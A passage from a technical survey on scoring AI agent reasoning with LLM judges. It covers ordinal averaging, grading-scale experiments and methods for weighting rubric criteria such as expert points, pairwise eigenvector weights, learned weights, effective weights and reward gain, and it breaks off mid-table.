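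The researchers also compare two traces about the same reaction, which would make good worked examples for a judge. Both agents had narrowed the possibilities to the same few mechanisms. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed starting with very little substrate, the material the reaction converts. The reaction should stall under the leading mechanism, which needs an extra substrate molecule, but keep going under two of its rivals. This proposal scored 2 for both design and prediction. Mistral Large 3 proposed adding some of the reaction's product at the start to see whether the system would "reset". That test had little to do with the main difference between its two leading mechanisms, and the agent didn't specify what data each would produce. It scored 1 for both.

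The scoring prompt restricts the judge further. The judge returns a score, its confidence, short quotations or paraphrases as evidence, and up to three sentences connecting the evidence to the score. The prompt also includes a "Do not reward" list, which the published template leaves as placeholders because its contents depend on the step. For analytical depth in the Tongji rubric, a designer might list length, a confident tone, and considerations that the agent mentions but never uses. The researchers varied the agents' instructions but not the judge's, so their experiments don't show how much such a list helps.

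### What averaging assumes

Even well-anchored bands establish only an order. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished ordinal scales, which put things in order, from interval scales, on which equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured. Places in a race are ordinal because the winner may finish a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale because a rise from 10 to 20 is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30.

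The bands "Poor", "Fair", "Good" and "Excellent" are ordinal. To average them, the designer has to give them numbers, and the average treats equal steps between those numbers as equal steps in quality. Suppose agent A is Good on all five dimensions, while agent B is Excellent on two and Fair on three. The table shows their averages under four codings that keep the bands in the same order.

| Numbers for Poor, Fair, Good, Excellent | Agent A | Agent B | Higher |
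|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | A |
| 0, 1, 3, 7 | 3.0 | 3.4 | B |
| 1.5, 4.5, 6.5, 9 (middles of the Tongji bands) | 6.5 | 6.3 | A |
| 3, 5, 6, 10 (also within the Tongji bands) | 6.0 | 7.0 | B |

The last two rows show that the order can reverse under the same rubric just because the judge picks different numbers within the same bands.

A short calculation shows when this can happen. Number the bands from 0 (Poor) to 3 (Excellent), let cₖ be the number assigned to band k, and let Aₖ and Bₖ be how many dimensions each agent has in band k or higher. With equal weights, A's sum of scores exceeds B's by

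Σ (cₖ − cₖ₋₁)(Aₖ − Bₖ), for k = 1, 2, 3.

Agent A is Good on five dimensions, while agent B is Excellent on two and Fair on three. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the values assigned to Fair, Good and Excellent, A's total minus B's is 3(c₂ − c₁) − 2(c₃ − c₂). A leads as long as the step from Good to Excellent is less than 1.5 times the step from Fair to Good. The ranking depends on these values because A has more dimensions at Good or above, but B has more at Excellent. If one agent had at least as many dimensions as the other at or above each band, no recoding that kept the bands in order could put it behind.

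Published benchmarks average ordinal levels too. Han and colleagues rate each report on everyday searches as 1 (unhelpful), 2 (deficient), 3 (acceptable) or 4 (perfect), and the best system, GPT-5.4 with search tools, averages 2.89. That average could come from 89% acceptable reports and 11% deficient ones, or from 63% perfect reports and 37% unhelpful ones, which would be a very different product for its users. Publishing the share of reports at each level would show which distribution produced the average.

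Averaging can still be reasonable, for example when a designer decides that the step from Fair to Good should count as much as the step from Good to Excellent. The numbers are then a policy choice about what matters, so it is worth checking whether other sensible numbers would change the ranking of agents.

### The grading-scale experiment

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of scale affects how well models agree with people, even if the numbers are partly a convention. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral 7B, all older than today's best judges. All raters could use fractions, so they could give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100. The experiment therefore tests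 the effect of the numerical range, not how many levels a scale should have.

The main measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which reaches 1 only if two sets of scores match in value as well as in order. For n items and k raters,

ICC = (Mᵢ − Mₑ) / (Mᵢ + (k − 1)Mₑ + (k/n)(Mᵣ − Mₑ)),

where Mᵢ, Mᵣ and Mₑ are mean squares, which measure the variation between items, the variation between raters and what is left over. To compare people with models, the researchers set k = 2, with the average human score as one rater and the average model score as the other. Suppose people score three answers 1, 2 and 3, and the models score them 2, 3 and 4. The ordinary correlation is a perfect 1, but the ICC is 0.67 because the models are always a point too high.

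The table gives the ICC between people and models on each of the six benchmarks, which supplied 25 items each.

| Benchmark | What the raters judge | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a text | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | Responses to moral dilemmas | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | Summaries of articles | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
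| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | Answers to open-ended requests | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale did best on four benchmarks and overall. The 0–10 scale did worst on five but best on MT-Bench. With only 25 items per benchmark, some of these differences could be chance. The average gap between human and model scores follows a similar pattern, with smaller differences. It was 11.1% of the range on the 0–5 scale, 12.2% on 0–10 and 11.5% on 0–100. Choosing a good judge matters more than choosing the range. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o's ICC with the human average was 0.816 and Mistral 7B's was 0.596.

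It is unclear why 0–5 beat 0–10. The researchers suggest that the range changes how raters translate quality into numbers, but they didn't test this. The human raters may have been partly responsible. The models agreed with one another slightly better on 0–10 (0.950) than on 0–5 (0.944), but agreement among the people fell from 0.957 on 0–5 to 0.941 on 0–10. The fall came mostly from the six men, whose agreement dropped from 0.904 to 0.836, while the six women's hardly changed. Random variation in the models' output seems a less likely cause, because when the researchers varied its amount for Llama and Gemini, 0–5 came first or tied for first in six of eight comparisons and was close behind in the other two.

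A small average gap can also hide poor judgment. On the 0–5 scale, the gap was 10.0% of the range for summaries and 13.0% for toxicity, but the ICC was much lower for summaries. When most items deserve similar scores, a judge can be close on every item and still fail to tell the better ones from the worse. The same could happen with traces if nearly all of them score around 7 or 8.

Scores also don't convert exactly from one range to another. Li and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to between 0 and 1 and compared the three scales, this time using the full benchmarks. The average ICC was 0.958 for moral dilemmas but only 0.740 for MT-Bench, where Mistral 7B's was 0.479. A score of 7.5 out of 10 on open-ended work therefore can't be assumed to equal 3.75 out of 5.

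These results apply only loosely to the Tongji rubric because the judges scored short texts rather than long traces, and the prompts mostly listed qualities to consider without describing each level. A 0–10 scale with each level described well might do as well as a 0–5 scale. But judging analytical depth is more like judging summaries than judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and agreement on summaries was low on every scale.

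### Yes/no, three levels or ten points

A judge using yes/no scoring has to round partial success up or down. A third level makes room for partial success, but the designer must then define two boundaries instead of one. A scale from 0 to 10 has ten boundaries between neighbouring numbers, and the Tongji descriptions address only three of them.

The results in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) seem to favour more levels. The researchers used four language models to check another model's verdicts on which of two answers was better, and kept only the verdicts that passed. Before checking, 61.7% of the verdicts were right. When the checkers answered true or false, 61.6% to 63.4% of the kept verdicts were right. When they scored seven criteria from 1 to 5, with a description for each level, 64.5% to 68.7% were right.

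However, a verdict had to average more than 4.5 out of 5 to pass, and a filter that strict often leaves a cleaner selection simply because it discards more doubtful cases. The two methods also used different numbers of criteria, so the gain may have little to do with the number of levels.

The same experiment also tested longer descriptions. With these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figure rose from 67.5% to 70.2%, but the other three checkers' figures fell slightly. Extra detail doesn't always help, and some of it may be irrelevant to the task. The short description of logical soundness runs from "illogical" through "mostly illogical", "partially logical" and "mostly logical" to "highly logical". Unlike the Tongji bands for decisions, these steps are in a clear order, but the judge still has to decide how many flaws "mostly" allows.

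Coarse scales can produce fine distinctions when many scores are combined. Ten yes/no criteria give eleven possible totals, as many as a 0–10 scale. Averaging over many traces also helps. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the two judges' scores for experiment design had a rank correlation of 0.55 across individual traces, but 0.98 when the researchers averaged 40 traces for each of the ten agents. A three-level scale can therefore be enough to compare models even when its scores are too noisy to grade a single run.

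A designer could replace the Tongji bands for decision-making rationality with four yes/no criteria: the agent identifies the main conflict, compares at least two options, supports its choice with facts from the trace, and acknowledges what the choice gives up. These criteria would miss some differences in quality, since a barely adequate comparison would count as much as an excellent one. But an agent that met three of the four would score 7.5 out of 10, and the developer would know which criterion it had failed.

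## Ways of setting the weights

Weights can come from the designers' own judgment, preference data, correlations among criteria, or adjustment during training, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), which studies rewards built from rubrics. Some weights express a criterion's importance, while others correct for overlap between criteria or for a judge's inconsistent verdicts.

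### Equal weights

Equal weighting gives each of K criteria a weight of 1/K, so it needs no input beyond the list of criteria. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) uses this rule within each of its dimensions, so each of n applicable criteria is worth 100/n points. In three of the dimensions, the judge multiplies those points by 1 if the answer meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One answer with seven criteria met one, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored (100/7) × (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 35.71.

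A designer who sets equal weights assumes that every dimension matters equally, so the result depends on how they divided the dimensions. If the Tongji rubric split tool use into two dimensions, choosing tools and timing the calls, it would have six dimensions weighted at 16.7% each. Tool use as a whole would rise from 20% to 33%, although nobody had decided that it mattered more.

Trivial criteria can also together outweigh an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, where an incorrect answer scores higher than the correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

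### Points from experts

Experts can instead assign points to each criterion. The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and those with negative points describe behaviour an answer should avoid. Like the penalties described earlier, negative points reduce the numerator of the score but don't count in the denominator.

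*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces three criteria for a question from someone whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for explaining how to relieve the strain and 6 for advising the person to text less and call more, and it loses 5 for failing to say which symptoms need professional help. On these three criteria alone, an answer with both pieces of advice but no warning scores (9 + 6 − 5) / 15 = 0.67. If the physician had instead awarded 5 points for including the warning, the same answer would score 15/20 = 0.75. Omitting the warning therefore lowers the score by a third of the maximum under the penalty, but by a quarter if including it earns points instead.

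An answer with neither piece of advice and no warning scores −0.33, and accounts of HealthBench differ on how to treat negative scores. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps them and restricts only the average over all conversations to between 0 and 1. The code in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises each negative score to 0 before averaging. Two conversations with scores of 0.8 and −0.4 would average 0.2 under the first rule and 0.4 under the second.

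Asking experts to assign points assumes that they can turn importance into numbers and that they all use the numbers the same way. Dividing by the total positive points solves part of the problem, because the score stays the same if a physician doubles every value. But it doesn't correct for one physician giving almost everything 8 to 10 points while another uses the whole range. Written rules can help a little. The designers' guide in *PanCanBench* (2026), a pancreatic cancer benchmark, ties points to clinical and informational importance. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a benchmark for research agents that uses a much shorter scale, from 1 for a nice-to-have to 3 for a core finding.

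It also matters whether experts have approved the points. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) applies points and penalties of this kind to agents that synthesise clinical evidence, but its author drafted the rubrics and physicians are still reviewing them.

### A fixed budget for each category

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) fixes each category's share of the score in advance, so that a category with many criteria can't dominate. Its benchmark, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks in which agents build financial spreadsheets from scratch. The rubric scores the finished workbook on 129 yes/no criteria in 12 categories. Accuracy has 3 criteria and 19% of the weight, while formatting has 36 criteria and 9.5%. If all 129 criteria counted equally, formatting would get 28% and accuracy about 2%.

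Finance experts set the category shares and sorted the criteria into four levels of importance, with base weights of 12, 5, 2 and 1. They also chose a discount for nine criteria that an agent can largely meet by keeping what was already in the input workbook. The weight of criterion i in category c is

wᵢ = W_c × bᵢdᵢ / Σ bⱼdⱼ,

where W_c is the category's share, bᵢ is the base weight and dᵢ is 0.35 for a discounted criterion and 1 for any other. The sum covers the criteria in that category that apply to the task. The "Assumptions" category has a share of 7% and seven criteria, so bᵢdᵢ adds up to 11.90 when all of them apply.

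| Level of importance | Number of criteria | bᵢdᵢ | Weight of each in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly important | 1 | 5.00 | 2.94% |
| Highly important, discounted | 2 | 1.75 | 1.03% |
| Not absolutely crucial | 2 | 1.00 | 0.59% |
| Important, discounted | 2 | 0.70 | 0.41% |

If the designers added another highly important criterion at full weight, the sum would rise to 16.90 and the criterion in the first row would fall to 2.07%, but the category would still have 7%. Likewise, when a criterion doesn't apply to a task, the others in its category share its weight.

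With the discount, a criterion that the experts called important oddly counts for less than one they called not absolutely crucial, because the weight combines importance with how well the criterion separates strong agents from weak ones. The discount also only partly solves the problem it addresses, since an agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would still score around 50%. Poeltl and colleagues' main measure is a stricter pass rate, on which the best agent reached 16%. They also report the weighted score because many agents passed no tasks.

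A budget works well when people can say how much each category should matter but can't foresee how many criteria it will need.

### Asking a language model for the weights

Experts are expensive, so some designers ask a language model for the weights. *AdaRubric* uses the same prompt to have the model generate the dimensions and weight them. A program then checks that the weights add up to 1, within 1%, but not whether they reflect how much each dimension matters.

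*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has the model label each criterion. "Essential" criteria cover critical facts or safety checks whose omission invalidates the response, "Important" ones strongly affect its quality, "Optional" ones are nice to have, and "Pitfall" ones mark common mistakes. The model doesn't have to choose between, say, 0.15 and 0.20, but the designer still has to decide how many optional criteria equal one essential criterion.

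Both approaches assume that a model can consider the whole list at once and judge each item's importance in proportion to the rest. Yang and colleagues doubt this, citing earlier findings that models rate text inconsistently and that their score on one attribute influences the next. In their tests, numerical weights from GPT-4.1 did slightly better than equal weights on four benchmarks and slightly worse on two. Labels in the style of *Rubrics as Rewards* did better than equal weights on all six, though by only 0.1 points on one.

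### Comparing two dimensions at a time

Judging which of two dimensions matters more is easier than dividing 100% among five. In 1977 the mathematician Thomas Saaty published a way to turn such comparisons into weights. The comparisons go into a matrix A, where aᵢⱼ is how many times as important dimension i is as dimension j. Each dimension is exactly as important as itself, so aᵢᵢ = 1, and reversing a comparison gives its reciprocal, so aⱼᵢ = 1/aᵢⱼ.

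If the comparisons agree perfectly with a set of weights, then aᵢⱼ = wᵢ/wⱼ for every pair. Multiplying row i by the weights gives

Σ aᵢⱼwⱼ = Σ (wᵢ/wⱼ)wⱼ = Kwᵢ.

The matrix therefore multiplies every weight by the same number, K. A list of numbers with this property is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the multiplier is its eigenvalue. Real comparisons rarely agree perfectly, so Saaty's method takes the principal eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue λ:

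Aw = λw, with Σ wᵢ = 1.

A computer can find it by starting with equal weights, multiplying them by the matrix, rescaling the result to sum to 1, and repeating those last two steps until the weights barely change.

Suppose the designer of the Tongji rubric considers logical rigour more important than each of the other four dimensions, which tie with one another. With a ratio of 2 for "more important", the matrix has these rows:

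| | Information | Analysis | Rigour | Decisions | Tools | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Each of the others | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

Multiplying the first row of comparisons by the weights gives 1 × 1/3 + 4 × 2 × 1/6 = 5/3, which is 5 times the first weight of 1/3. The eigenvalue, 5, equals the number of dimensions, so the weights reproduce every comparison exactly.

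Now suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, again with a ratio of 2.

| | A | B | C | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.49 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.31 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.20 |

The order is sensible, but the ratios are inconsistent. If A is twice as important as B, and B twice as important as C, then A should be four times as important as C, but the matrix has 2. The eigenvector is a compromise that gives A about 1.6 times the weight of B and 2.5 times that of C. The largest eigenvalue is about 3.05.

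The largest eigenvalue never falls below K and equals K only when the comparisons are consistent, so the excess measures how far they conflict. Saaty's consistency index is

CI = (λ − K) / (K − 1),

and the consistency ratio divides it by the average index of random matrices of the same size. For three dimensions that average is about 0.58. The example has a CI of 0.027 and a ratio of about 0.05, below the customary limit of 0.10. If C had instead beaten A, the three comparisons would form a circle. All three weights would be 1/3, the eigenvalue would be 3.5 and the ratio 0.43. The equal weights would then be a product of contradiction, and the ratio would alert the designer to this.

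### Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting

Yang and colleagues automated Saaty's approach in October 2026. Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), gives a language model the user's prompt, the full list of criteria and two criteria to compare, but no candidate answers. The model then picks the criterion that should carry more weight, or neither.

The order of the options can sway a model's choice, so ICW presents every pair in both orders and counts a preference only if both replies agree. Otherwise the pair is a tie. Saaty let people rate degrees of importance on a scale from 1 to 9, but ICW uses one fixed ratio for every preference, so even a sensible order, like A, B and C above, has a consistency ratio above 0. Yang and colleagues prove that the eigenvector still preserves such an order. If A ranks above B, every entry in A's row is at least as large as the entry in the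 same column of B's row, and at least one is larger, so A's weighted sum is larger too.

If the consistency ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the model compares every pair again, given the earlier verdicts and reasons. ICW uses the revised matrix only if its ratio is lower than the original's. The experiments allowed one round of revision.

The researchers tested the method on six benchmarks in which each item has a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. They removed any existing weights and gave every method the same criteria and the same yes/no verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so that only the weights differed. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons. Accuracy is the share of items in which the better response gets the higher score, with half credit for ties.

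| Benchmark | What the pairs test | Equal weights | Weights requested directly | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | Hard cases with misleading surface features | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | Answers to scholarly questions | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | Correctness in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench, chat | Subtle differences in content | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.769 |
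| RewardBench, hard chat | Subtle differences between chat replies | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | Following exact constraints | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.762 |

ICW beat equal weights on all six, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Comparing the pairs separately seems to matter, since accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 0.758, slightly below equal weights, when the model compared them all in a single query. Without the revision round, accuracy on the hard chat pairs fell to 0.804.

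The researchers chose the ratio and the threshold separately for each benchmark, which may make the method look somewhat better than it is. Still, every ratio they tried from 2 upwards beat the strongest rival on average across four of the benchmarks. They also repeated the test with four other judges, and ICW scored lower than equal weights in only one of the resulting combinations, with 0.580 against 0.583 on ResearchQA.

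All of these tests compare finished responses, not agent traces. They show that the weights help predict which response people prefer or which is correct, but not whether similar weights would help a judge tell sound agent reasoning from unsound.

Each round takes K(K − 1) queries for K criteria, which is 20 for the five Tongji dimensions but 380 for 20 criteria. On the benchmarks, GPT-4.1 processed between about 40,000 and 186,000 input tokens per item. The weights of a general rubric don't depend on the work being scored, so the comparisons are needed only once and a panel of people could make them. A panel may be preferable in medicine and other specialised fields, where Yang and colleagues warn that the model may not know which criteria matter.

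### Learning weights from scores and preferences

A designer can also infer weights from how people judge whole pieces of work. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with 1,240 student answers to four chemistry exam questions. They knew each answer's total mark and which criteria it met, but not what each criterion was worth. Least-squares regression finds the weights that minimise

Σ (tᵢ − Σ wⱼyᵢⱼ)²,

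where tᵢ is the mark for answer i and yᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not. The weights came out close to whole numbers and explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks on three of the questions. The teaching assistants had evidently followed a points scheme, which the regression recovered.

Preferences carry less information than marks, because they don't show how much better one piece of work is. A standard approach is logistic regression, which models the probability that someone prefers trace A to trace B as

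P = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), where D = Σ βⱼ(Aⱼ − Bⱼ).

Here Aⱼ and Bⱼ are the two traces' scores on dimension j. The fitted values of β are those that make people's actual choices most probable. If none is negative, dividing each by their sum gives the weights.

Learned weights reflect whatever influenced the evaluators' judgments. If evaluators favour polished traces, dimensions that correlate with polish gain weight. The method also needs varied data. If no agent in the sample makes an unauthorised payment, the preferences provide no basis for setting the penalty for one. If information gathering and analytical depth always rise and fall together, the regression can't separate how much each mattered to the evaluators.

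### Discounting criteria that overlap

Correlations can also help reduce the weight of criteria that repeat one another. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) takes a judge's scores on sample responses and calculates their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each criterion varies and how much pairs of criteria vary together. It sets the weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2) × 1, where 1 is a column of ones. This is equivalent to transforming the scores to remove their correlations and then weighting them equally.

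In an example with three criteria that vary equally, the first two have a correlation of 0.8 and the third is independent of both. The first two each get a raw weight of 1/√1.8 = 0.745, and the third gets 1. After rescaling, the weights are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. The overlapping pair has 60% of the total, down from 67% under equal weights. As the correlation approaches 1, the pair's share falls only to about 59%, compared with 50% if the designer merged the two criteria, so deleting a duplicate works better than reducing its weight.

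The discount treats correlated criteria as redundant, but a halo effect or the agents' general ability could also explain the correlation, as with MCP-Bench. The calculation does not account for the importance of each criterion.

Results for this method are mixed. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it beat equal weights on all six benchmarks and ranked second to ICW. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and used a model's importance ratings from 1 to 5 as the starting weights. Adding the correlation discount lowered accuracy from 73.20% to 72.20% with one judge and raised it from 73.00% to 73.27% with another.

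### Giving unsteady judgments less weight

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, base the weights on how steady each verdict is. The judge answers the same yes/no question in six paraphrased forms, and the majority verdict counts. If five of the six answers are yes, the average is 5/6 and its distance from the majority verdict is 1/6. The researchers compare this distance with those in a calibration set of about 2,000 verdicts whose correct answers they know. For calibration verdicts, the distance runs from the average to the correct answer, so it is large when the judge was wavering or wrong. The raw weight is

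p = (1 + m) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of calibration verdicts and m is how many have a distance at least as large as the new one. A unanimous verdict has a distance of 0 and gets a raw weight of 1. Suppose N is 1,999 and 399 calibration verdicts have a distance of 1/6 or more. The five-to-one verdict then gets 400/2,000 = 0.2. In a rubric with two unanimous verdicts and this one, the final weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09.

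Across three judges and five preference benchmarks, the method beat equal weights every time, by 1.5 to 13.4 points. Some of the gain came from the majority vote. Where the gain was largest, voting with equal weights raised accuracy from 0.625 to 0.682, and the complete method reached 0.759.

A serious drawback of this approach for agent reasoning is that it would shift weight from rigour towards simple checks, because it is easier to judge whether an agent called the map tool than whether its argument holds together. The weights also change from one trace to the next, so two agents could get scores based on different priorities. A verdict can also be steady but wrong. Pan and colleagues prove that a correct verdict will seldom get a very low weight if the new cases resemble the calibration set, but this doesn't guarantee that wrong verdicts get low weights. Unsteady verdicts are perhaps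 more useful as a sign that a criterion needs clearer wording or a human judge.

*AdaRubric* applies a related idea to the steps of an agent's trace. The judge scores each step on each dimension from 1 to 5 and adds a "confidence" between 0 and 1, which is low if the step has little to do with that dimension. Confidence weighting raised the correlation with human rankings from 0.72 to 0.75 on a web-browsing benchmark. But the published formula multiplies each score by its confidence and leaves the confidences out of the denominator, so low-confidence steps pull the score down. If only two of ten equally weighted steps involve tools, and both earn 5 with full confidence while the rest have a confidence of 0, the score for tool use is 10/10 = 1 out of 5, whereas dividing by the sum of the confidences would give 10/2 = 5.

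### Testing weights against expert judgment

Weights that claim to express importance should follow what experts consider necessary. Aich and colleagues test this with the content validity ratio, which is based on how many members of a panel call a criterion essential. They rank the criteria once by the size of their weights and once by this ratio, then calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. With no ties, it is

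ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (K(K² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between criterion i's two ranks. Suppose four criteria have weights of 5, 3, 2 and 1, and get 5, 4, 2 and 3 essential votes from a panel of five. Only the last two change places, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A negative value would mean that the rubric tends to give more weight to the less essential criteria.

Among 48 rubrics written by human experts, the average correlation was only 0.195, and 10 rubrics had a negative one. Because GPT-5.5 simulated the panel, a negative correlation may come from the model's error rather than the expert's. Many criteria also tie because there are only five votes. A designer who finds a negative correlation should check the criteria responsible before changing anything.

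The correlation depends only on the order of the weights, so Aich and colleagues also calculated the share of the total weight on criteria that most of the panel calls essential. They tested both measures by moving weight in steps from essential to inessential criteria. The correlation dropped from 0.19 to −0.52 at the first step and then barely changed, while the share kept falling, from 72% to 47%, 25% and 8%. Unlike the correlation, the share can also be calculated for a rubric with equal weights, which have no order.

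Reading the criteria can't replace such a test. Sixteen of the 17 measures that the researchers used to detect other faults in a rubric didn't respond when only the weights changed.

### When nobody can justify other weights

Equal weights are a reasonable choice if the designer has no evidence for different ones and experts can't agree. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that equal weights on well-chosen predictors often work nearly as well as fitted weights, and sometimes better when data are scarce, because fitted weights partly reflect chance. Equal weights are also easy to explain and leave less room for adjusting the weights until a favoured model wins.

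More elaborate weights also usually bring only modest gains. Qian and colleagues found that combining scores through a hierarchy of categories lowered accuracy by 0.6 points with one judge and 1.7 with the other. Their baseline already used a model's importance ratings, so this doesn't show that equal weights would have done as well, but it gives little reason to prefer an elaborate scheme. The choice of judge can matter far more. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 80.2% when Gemini 3.5 Flash checked the criteria and 58.9% when GPT-4.1 mini did. ICW added 2.8 points with Gemini and 1.8 with GPT-4.1 mini.

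This argument is strongest for a few broad dimensions that are all plainly important, like those in the Tongji rubric. It is weak for a long list that mixes facts with formatting, because those items clearly differ in importance. For such a list, even roughly dividing the criteria into essential and optional is easier to defend than weighting them equally. In either case, the designer should fix the weights before seeing any agent's scores, then check whether other defensible weights would change the ranking.

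## How much a weight changes the score and the ranking

A dimension's stated weight determines how many points it can contribute to the total. Its effect on the ranking also depends on how much the agents' scores on that dimension differ. If every agent scores 7 for logical rigour in the Tongji rubric, the dimension adds 1.4 points to each total and can't change the ranking, even if its weight is doubled.

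### Effective weight

The effective weight of a dimension is the share of the variation in total scores that it accounts for. Write xᵢ for the scores on dimension i, wᵢ for its stated weight and S for the total. The variance of S measures how widely the totals spread, and the covariance of xᵢ and S measures how far the two rise and fall together. Since S = Σ wᵢxᵢ,

Var(S) = Cov(Σ wᵢxᵢ, S) = Σ wᵢ Cov(xᵢ, S).

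Dividing each term by Var(S) gives the effective weights, which add up to 1:

eᵢ = wᵢ Cov(xᵢ, S) / Var(S).

A rubric might weight five uncorrelated dimensions at 20% each, with scores that have a standard deviation of 2 points for tool use and 0.5 points for each of the other four. Because the dimensions are uncorrelated, each contributes wᵢ² Var(xᵢ) to the variance of the total score. That is 0.2² × 2² = 0.16 for tool use and 0.2² × 0.5² = 0.01 for each of the others. Tool use therefore has an effective weight of 0.16/0.20 = 80%, and the others have 5% each, so the ranking mostly reflects tool use even though the stated weights are equal.

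The designer could equalise the effective weights by making the stated weights inversely proportional to the standard deviations, which gives 5.9% for tool use and 23.5% for each of the other dimensions. Whether this improves the rubric depends on why the spreads differ. If the agents really do differ more in tool use, equalising understates that difference. If the judge gives nearly everyone a 7 or 8 for rigour out of habit, the narrow spread is little evidence that the agents are similarly rigorous. But increasing the weight on rigour also amplifies the noise in its scores, and noise may account for most of the variation when the spread is small.

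A dimension's effective weight also depends on how it correlates with the others. Suppose all five dimensions have the same weight and spread, but a halo effect makes four of them correlate at 0.8 with one another while tool use is independent of them. Each of the four then has an effective weight of 23.3%, and tool use has only 6.8%. An effective weight can even be negative, as it would be for a dimension that rewards economical searching if the agents with the highest totals also ran the most redundant searches.

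Effective weights are calculated from a particular set of scores, so they change with the agents being compared. A rule against unauthorised payments, for example, has an effective weight of zero until an agent breaks it. Effective weights also depend on whether the scores are for individual traces or are averages for each agent, because scores for information gathering, say, may vary greatly between tasks but hardly at all between agents. To find out which dimensions most affect the ranking of agents, an evaluator should calculate the covariances from each agent's average scores.

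### Reward gain

Effective weights are calculated from the scores that the judge gave, which may reflect real quality better on some criteria than on others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, from November 2026, measures this with a criterion's "reward gain", the gap between the judge's average scores for responses that satisfy the criterion and for responses that don't:

Δₖ = E[Dₖ | Yₖ = 1] − E[Dₖ | Yₖ = 0].

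Here Dₖ is the judge's score on criterion k, Yₖ is 1 if the response truly satisfies it and 0 if not, and E denotes an average. Satisfying the criterion raises the expected total by wₖΔₖ, not wₖ.

With yes/no verdicts, the gain is the judge's pass rate on cases that meet the criterion minus its pass rate on cases that don't. A judge might pass 95% of the cases that meet a simple criterion and 5% of those that don't, for a gain of 0.9. On a subtle criterion, those rates might be 75% and 45%, for a gain of 0.3. If the two criteria have equal weights, the simple one has three times the influence.

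The experiments mostly used a finer score, the judge's log-probability of answering "yes" minus its log-probability of answering "no". With a small model, Mistral-7B, as the judge, the gains on the PointRubric dataset averaged 22.0, with a standard deviation of 9.3.

To trace the effect on rankings, the researchers compared pairs of responses in which response i satisfies more criteria than response j. With K equally weighted criteria, the difference between their total scores has three parts:

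Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E,

B = Δ̄(nᵢ − nⱼ) / K,

G = (1/K) Σ (Δₖ − Δ̄)(Yᵢₖ − Yⱼₖ),

where nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of criteria satisfied and Δ̄ is the average gain. B is the difference that would remain if all gains were equal, and it always favours the better response as long as the average gain is positive. G comes from the inequality of the gains. E collects the judge's deviations from its usual scores.

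For example, suppose three criteria have gains of 12, 3 and 3, which average 6. If the better response satisfies only the last two criteria and the worse one only the first, then B = 6 × 1/3 = 2 and G = (−3 − 3 − 6)/3 = −4, so the worse response scores 2 points higher unless E makes up the difference. If the better response instead satisfies only the first two and the worse one only the third, G is +2, which raises the better response's lead from 2 points to 4.

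Actual errors were concentrated where G was negative. The table shows the share of pairs in the correct order. The second dataset, RubricHub-6, has 16 criteria per prompt and model-generated labels.

| Judge | Dataset | G positive | G negative |
|---|---|---|---|
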